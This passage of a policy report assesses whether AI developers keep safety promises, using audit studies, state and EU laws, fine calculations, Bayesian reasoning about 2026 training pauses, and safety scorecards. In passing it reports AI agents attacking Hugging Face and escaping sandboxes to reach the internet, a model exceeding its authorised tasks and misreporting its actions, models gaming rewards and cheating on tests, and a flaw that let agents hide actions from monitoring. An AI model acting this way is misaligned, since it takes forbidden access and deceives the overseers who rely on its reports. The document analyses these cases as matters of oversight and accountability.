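The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other group, the researchers:

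- assigned auditors to plants at random;
- paid them a fixed fee from a central fund;
- sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements;
- paid auditors more for accurate readings in the second year.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their emissions. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

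Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the study is strong evidence that the new system caused the change, though it is less clear which part of the system mattered most. Measuring a chimney's emissions again is also easier than checking whether a safety argument is sound. But a second team could check many facts about an AI launch, such as whether the firm ran every test it had promised and whether the results reached the people who approved the release.

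Illinois could copy much of this design. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. The main obstacle is that few people outside the AI firms understand the most advanced models, and some of those people have worked for the firms or hope to.

### What staff can tell the board and the state

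Employees can catch problems that a yearly audit is unlikely to catch, such as a dispute over a three-week launch delay. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the firm with authority over them or the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

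Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protection before passing the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The protection also doesn't cover talking to journalists, and engineers outside safety roles have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Still, a developer can't use a contract to stop covered employees from going to the attorney general, which limits agreements like the ones OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign.

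SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives directors a source of bad news besides the chief executive. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the firm does not have to share it with that person.

A quarterly report may arrive too late, though, because a warning made just after one briefing could reach directors more than two months after the launch. The chief executive will normally receive the warning too, and if the safety team is small, it may be easy to guess who wrote it. A board that takes its promise seriously could ask to see any warning about a pending launch within a day.

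Illinois has nearly identical rules. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff there depend on general employment law.

Legal protection may not persuade someone with millions of dollars in shares to speak out. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees had revealed 17% of them. In healthcare, where federal law often lets whistleblowers claim part of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. None of the three state AI laws offers whistleblowers a reward.

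### European rules on risk culture and incentives

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and order a firm to restrict, withdraw or recall it. No American rule in the table gives a regulator that power.

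The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it. The safety chapter requires signatories to define who oversees systemic risk, who manages it and who checks that the process works. It suggests giving the oversight role to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee.

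Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, and giving the people who assess risks enough independence and the right incentives to discourage excessive risk-taking. The mention of incentives is the closest any of these rules comes to regulating pay.

A firm could follow that example by not tying the safety team's bonuses to launch dates, without changing the chief executive's shares. The AI Office could ask how much each person who approves a launch would lose if the share price fell 1%, but the code does not require firms to report this.

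Signatories must normally give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. Officials therefore get information sooner than they would from a yearly audit, but may have little time to act on it before the launch.

### A month's head start against the maximum fine

Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers raise q, the chance of punishment, in the report's inequality s × ΔV ≤ q × F + r + m. Fines raise F, the personal penalty, but only slightly if the firm pays them.

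Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. That is about $5.4 billion a month. If releasing a new model a month early added 5% to that month's revenue, the gain would be about $271 million. The table compares that hypothetical gain with the expected cost of the maximum fine, using $65 billion as the annual turnover for the EU fine.

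| Maximum fine | Expected cost if q is 10% | Expected cost if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $3 million (New York or Illinois, repeat violation) | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| $1.95 billion (EU) | $195 million | $975 million |

Only the EU fine at a 50% chance of punishment outweighs the extra revenue. The EU fine would break even at a chance of about 14%. The state fines hardly matter at any value of q, because at this rate Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Even if costs used up nine tenths of the extra revenue, the remaining $27 million would be 27 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

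California could seek a separate fine for each violation but would need about 271 maximum fines to cancel the gain. Its lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing SB 53. PYMNTS reports that the original version of New York's law allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These higher maximums would not have changed the comparison much.

The EU fine is a weaker deterrent than its maximum suggests. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and they base it on the previous year's turnover. If a firm's revenue had grown fourfold since then, the maximum in this example would fall to about $488 million, and the break-even chance would rise to about 56%. A lead over rivals could also be worth far more than one month's sales. If breaking a promise added $10 billion to the firm's value, even the full $1.95 billion fine would offset only about a fifth of the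 gain.

The comparison has the same result for an executive who owns part of the firm. None of the three state laws fines executives or directors personally for breaking the framework. The laws probably have more effect through the other terms in the comparison. An unfavorable audit could hurt an executive's reputation (r), and a whistleblower's evidence could support a larger lawsuit under another law.

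### Federal powers over broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the firm meant to mislead. If an AI firm told business customers that it tested every model for a dangerous ability and then skipped the test, the FTC would have a fairly clear case. It would be much harder to enforce a promise to "strive" for safety, or one the firm had openly withdrawn before acting differently.

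For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order against the firm, and it can seek fines if the firm breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken the order. The settlement required Mark Zuckerberg to certify the company's compliance personally, with possible civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. Personal certification is a better model for raising F than the state fines, because a penalty for a false statement would fall on the person who signed it.

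On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry into AI safety had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry could give investigators documents that outsiders never see, but it is not evidence that any of the firms broke the law.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. In 2026, ten Republican attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Sam Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public.

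The SEC can question a draft prospectus and delay an offering until the disclosures are adequate. It could press OpenAI to explain which deals Altman stepped aside from and what his recusal covered, but it can't reject an offering just because the board is conflicted. The SEC usually publishes its correspondence with a company after the offering, so outsiders can eventually see which questions it asked.

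Federal action could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

President Trump has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

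How much the accord adds depends on details such as who selects the auditor, whether executives can sit on the committee, and whether the committee can stop a launch. If the firms choose and pay their own auditors, they will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. But the accord is also a public promise, so the FTC could treat it as deception if a firm told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a firm that had hired a lenient auditor.

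## Checking whether a promise was kept when it cost money

A firm's actions when caution was expensive are usually better evidence of its commitment than the way it arranged its board. Setting up a safety committee costs little, and years may pass before anyone learns whether its members would stop anything, whereas halting a training run costs money immediately.

Suppose keeping a promise cost an executive $20 million, and breaking it would have brought an expected penalty (q × F in the report's inequality) of $15 million. If the executive kept it, reputation and conscience (r and m) were together probably worth at least $5 million to them. If keeping the promise had cost only $10 million, fear of the penalty could explain the decision, and an outsider would learn nothing about r or m.

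When judging an episode, it helps to ask what the firm gave up, whether it had a choice, who outside the firm verified what it did, and whether a firm that cared only about profit would have done the same.

### Two examples with Bayes' rule

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a firm is committed, meaning that it would accept a real loss to keep its safety promises. The firm then pauses training while a regulator is threatening to sue. The outsider guesses that a committed firm would pause in that situation 80% of the time, and an uncommitted one 50% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the firm is committed:

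(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.32 / 0.62 ≈ 52%

Now suppose the pause was expensive and nobody forced it. Even a committed firm might not think it necessary, so the outsider puts its chance of pausing at 60%. An uncommitted firm would do it only 10% of the time:

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 80%

The second pause is much better evidence of commitment, even though a committed firm was less likely to make it than the first. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a committed firm is to pause than an uncommitted one. A committed firm is 1.6 times as likely to pause in the first example and six times as likely in the second.

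A decision not to pause is also evidence. If the firm had reached the second situation and carried on, the same guesses would lower the 40% to about 23%. An outsider can make that update only after learning that the firm had a reason to pause, and firms rarely announce that they considered pausing and decided against it.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In 2026, three of the main developers reported slowing down for safety reasons.

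| Step | Dates | Stated reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks, announced 18 August; largest run held until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | Training resumed under tighter controls |
| OpenAI pauses again | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Training resumed without internet access |
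| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | The model exceeded its authorised tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November |
| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and some training | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | Claude models had got into real computer systems | Outside tests and most training resumed |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it on 15 September | Safety and security | Unclear |

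OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let work resume case by case. For two weeks, it also stopped training models it planned to release with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

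OpenAI says the security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. It does estimate the continuing cost of its new monitoring, which takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of the work it monitors. At that rate, monitoring $100 million of work would cost about $20 million more. In *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese report, 杨 writes that executives gave no estimate of how long the new procedures would delay OpenAI's models. 杨 also raises a possible effect on the company's stock market listing.

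OpenAI's pause is more impressive because it had no public assurance that Anthropic, its closest rival, would slow down too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August, Anthropic said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI still doesn't seem to have lost much ground. According to thezvi, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because Astra was impressive.

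Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. Following that rule counts as keeping a promise. But Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and frightened customers. A firm that cared only about profit would probably have paused for a while too, so this episode is closer to the first Bayesian example than to the second.

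The longer pause on the largest training run is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI had already restarted smaller runs under stricter controls and could have argued that those controls were good enough for the largest one.

OpenAI's conduct before the attack counts against it. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to a hacking test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later. Stopping then would have cost much less than the August pause. The staff may not have understood what they were seeing, in which case the episode is evidence of poor monitoring rather than unwillingness to pay for safety.

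OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped it validate its account of the attack. That gives outsiders some confidence about what the agents did, but they mostly have to take the company's word for the length and scope of the training pause.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability, and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

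### The September pause and the shelved model

The September pause is better evidence of commitment because OpenAI stopped more work over a much smaller incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. The pause also came at a bad time for business. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and thezvi soon considered it clearly the best model available.

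However, OpenAI was already facing official inquiries and had a listing to prepare for, so it stood to benefit from looking careful. It seems fair to guess that a committed firm would be about twice as likely to pause as an uncommitted one. On that guess, the pause would raise the estimated chance that OpenAI is committed from 40% to about 57%.

It is unclear how quickly OpenAI acted, because reports disagree on the date of the incident. OpenAI's 11-day pause ended on 1 October, so it began around 20 September, which is when Press Trust of India says the incident happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. If NDTV is right, OpenAI carried on for more than two weeks before pausing, which would make the pause less impressive.

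While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, and the company says it fixed these flaws before resuming. Outsiders can confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

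The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. A model that misreports its own actions is difficult to sell to businesses, so a purely commercial firm might have held it back too. The wait was also fairly short. In *AI #195*, thezvi lists its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, among OpenAI's new models on 19 November, at most about seven weeks after GPT-6.1's planned October launch.

Tests of the successor suggest that OpenAI may have fixed a related problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to improve its score 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Cheating on a task is a different fault from going beyond it, though. The tests also come from Gray Swan, a start-up whose co-founder and chief scientist, Zico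 Kolter, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but an outsider should still treat Kolter's two roles as a conflict of interest and look for a second set of tests.

### Anthropic's halts and Meta's delay

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company then paused outside organisations' tests of the hacking abilities of unreleased models (for "several weeks", according to Reuters) and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

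The halt to outside tests is weak evidence that Anthropic gave up money for safety. These tests are a safety measure, so stopping them reduces a firm's revenue only if it delays a launch. Anthropic's post doesn't mention a delay. Pausing training is more likely to have cost Anthropic money, but it gives no estimate. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, though some high-risk parts still needed manual review.

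Anthropic disclosed these pauses only on 31 August, more than two weeks after saying that a pause on its most capable models wasn't required. Both statements can be true, because it stopped only part of its training. But anyone comparing the two firms' announcements in mid-August would probably have thought Anthropic less cautious than it was.

Some of Anthropic's best evidence comes from before the incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Thezvi puts the company's headcount at about 5,300 in September, so those engineers were about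 3% of the staff.

Although no public scandal forced these steps, a profit-seeking firm would have had reasons to take them. Models that cheat in training can become worse products, and Anthropic's models are valuable enough to protect from theft. The company also described the steps in a post about its own failures, when it needed to reassure people. Its admissions are easier to believe because they don't help it. Anthropic admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks, and that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

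Outsiders could confirm some of the incidents but not how much the response cost. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR.

A larger test for Anthropic is whether it will slow down when its rivals don't. Thezvi interprets its prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will pace development only if the whole industry does. Business Today has since reported a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model. If Anthropic chose the delay alone and no incident forced it, that would be better evidence of its credibility than anything it did in August.

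Meta's delay is the weakest of the five cases. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg cited the delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. Because he controls the company, nobody there could have forced the delay on him, and an expensive delay would therefore be good evidence of his own views. But his remark doesn't include the delay's length or cost, which outsiders would need to judge whether it was expensive.

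### Scoring many promises at once

Case studies cover only a few dramatic decisions, while a scorecard can cover many promises at many firms if the scorers can find out what the firms did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers answered each question separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

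Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives two averages for this promise, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The 17% figure fits the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three tests, and if the other two companies that scored above zero met one each, the average is 17%.

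Only Google and Inflection got credit for giving their trust and safety teams real power, for example by making safety assessments part of the launch process. OpenAI had the highest total score but did not get credit on this question. The answer to this question may be more useful than the total score to an outsider who wants to know who can delay a launch.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and relies more on judgment. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, based largely on public material (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No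 Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House promises, Wang and colleagues | 80.0% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Safety frameworks, Future of Life Institute | B− | C+ | C | C− |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |

The last row concerns how well a company is preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. No company did better than D+.

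NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that four of the nine companies, including xAI, didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method doesn't suit firms whose models anyone can download and modify. The reviewers finished before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack, so the grades don't reflect how any firm responded to the summer's incidents.

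### Scoring disclosure and scoring conduct

Both scorecards mostly measure what companies disclose. Suppose two firms each do 24 of the 30 things Wang and colleagues looked for. If one publishes evidence of all 24 and the other of only 12, the first scores 80% and the second 40%. A firm can raise its score by publishing more evidence, which a firm with good security may have sound reasons not to do.

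The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images mainly because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues disclose these choices and recommend that future promises specify what evidence would show that a firm had kept them.

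A conduct score would start from occasions when a promise required the firm to do something, and ask whether it did. Three promises in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework show how this might work:

- OpenAI had to slow work on a model that might reach the Critical level until it had suitable safeguards. By its own account, it did so with Astra.
- It said it would update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that it had rated Astra Critical without doing so.
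- It said it would review the framework at least once a year. By September 2026 the text was 17 months old, but OpenAI could have reviewed it and changed nothing.

One promise was apparently kept, one was broken and one is unclear. The first was the most expensive, so a simple count would be unfair to OpenAI. The missed update still matters because OpenAI chose Astra's safeguards while under pressure to release the model, when written standards would have been most useful.

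### The companies that promised to serve everyone

An earlier corporate promise shows why outsiders should compare signatories with firms that didn't sign. In August 2019, 181 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, an association of large US companies, signed a statement promising to serve customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign the statement. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) reports that 47 of the 48 companies that answered had not sought their board's approval. Boards normally approve major changes of direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the chief executives didn't expect the statement to change much. Their follow-up, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), examined the documents of more than 100 signatories.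 The companies had generally kept rules that put shareholders first and still paid directors largely in stock.

In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, first circulated in 2020, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than other firms in the same industries and had spent more on lobbying.

There are good objections to both sets of findings. Many signatories said that the statement described how they already worked. If so, a sincere company had no reason to ask its board or rewrite its rules. A company can also treat its workers better without changing its bylaws. Raghunandan and Rajgopal relied mainly on violations from before 2019, which can't show that anyone broke a promise made that year. Regulators may also inspect large, well-known companies more often.

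Even so, if the statement required no change, the public gained nothing from it. The same problem arises with the White House promises. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the promises. If so, outsiders can learn from the difference which firms were more careful or more open, but not whether signing changed what they did.

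### Few cases, and firms choose which ones to publish

OpenAI's two training pauses are not independent evidence of commitment, because both came in the same few months, under the same public scrutiny and before the same planned listing. If scrutiny explains the first pause, it probably explains part of the second. If the first pause is 1.6 times as likely from a committed firm as from an uncommitted one, and the second is twice as likely, treating them as independent would raise the estimated probability of commitment from 40% to about 68%, which is too high.

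Selective disclosure can distort the record more. Suppose a firm faces ten expensive safety decisions, keeps its promise in five and breaks it in five. It publicises four of the five it kept, and outsiders discover one of the five it broke. In the public record, the firm kept its promise in four of five cases, or 80%, when the true figure is 50%.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily announced their training pauses in 2026, but the June decision to let OpenAI's agents carry on became public only after the attack on Hugging Face led to an investigation. If the agents had stopped by themselves, outsiders might never have heard about the decision. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much.

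People inside the firms could correct some of this. Thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to let in some embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within the company. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could keep a dated list of every alarm or test result that might have justified a pause, including those after which the firm decided to carry on.
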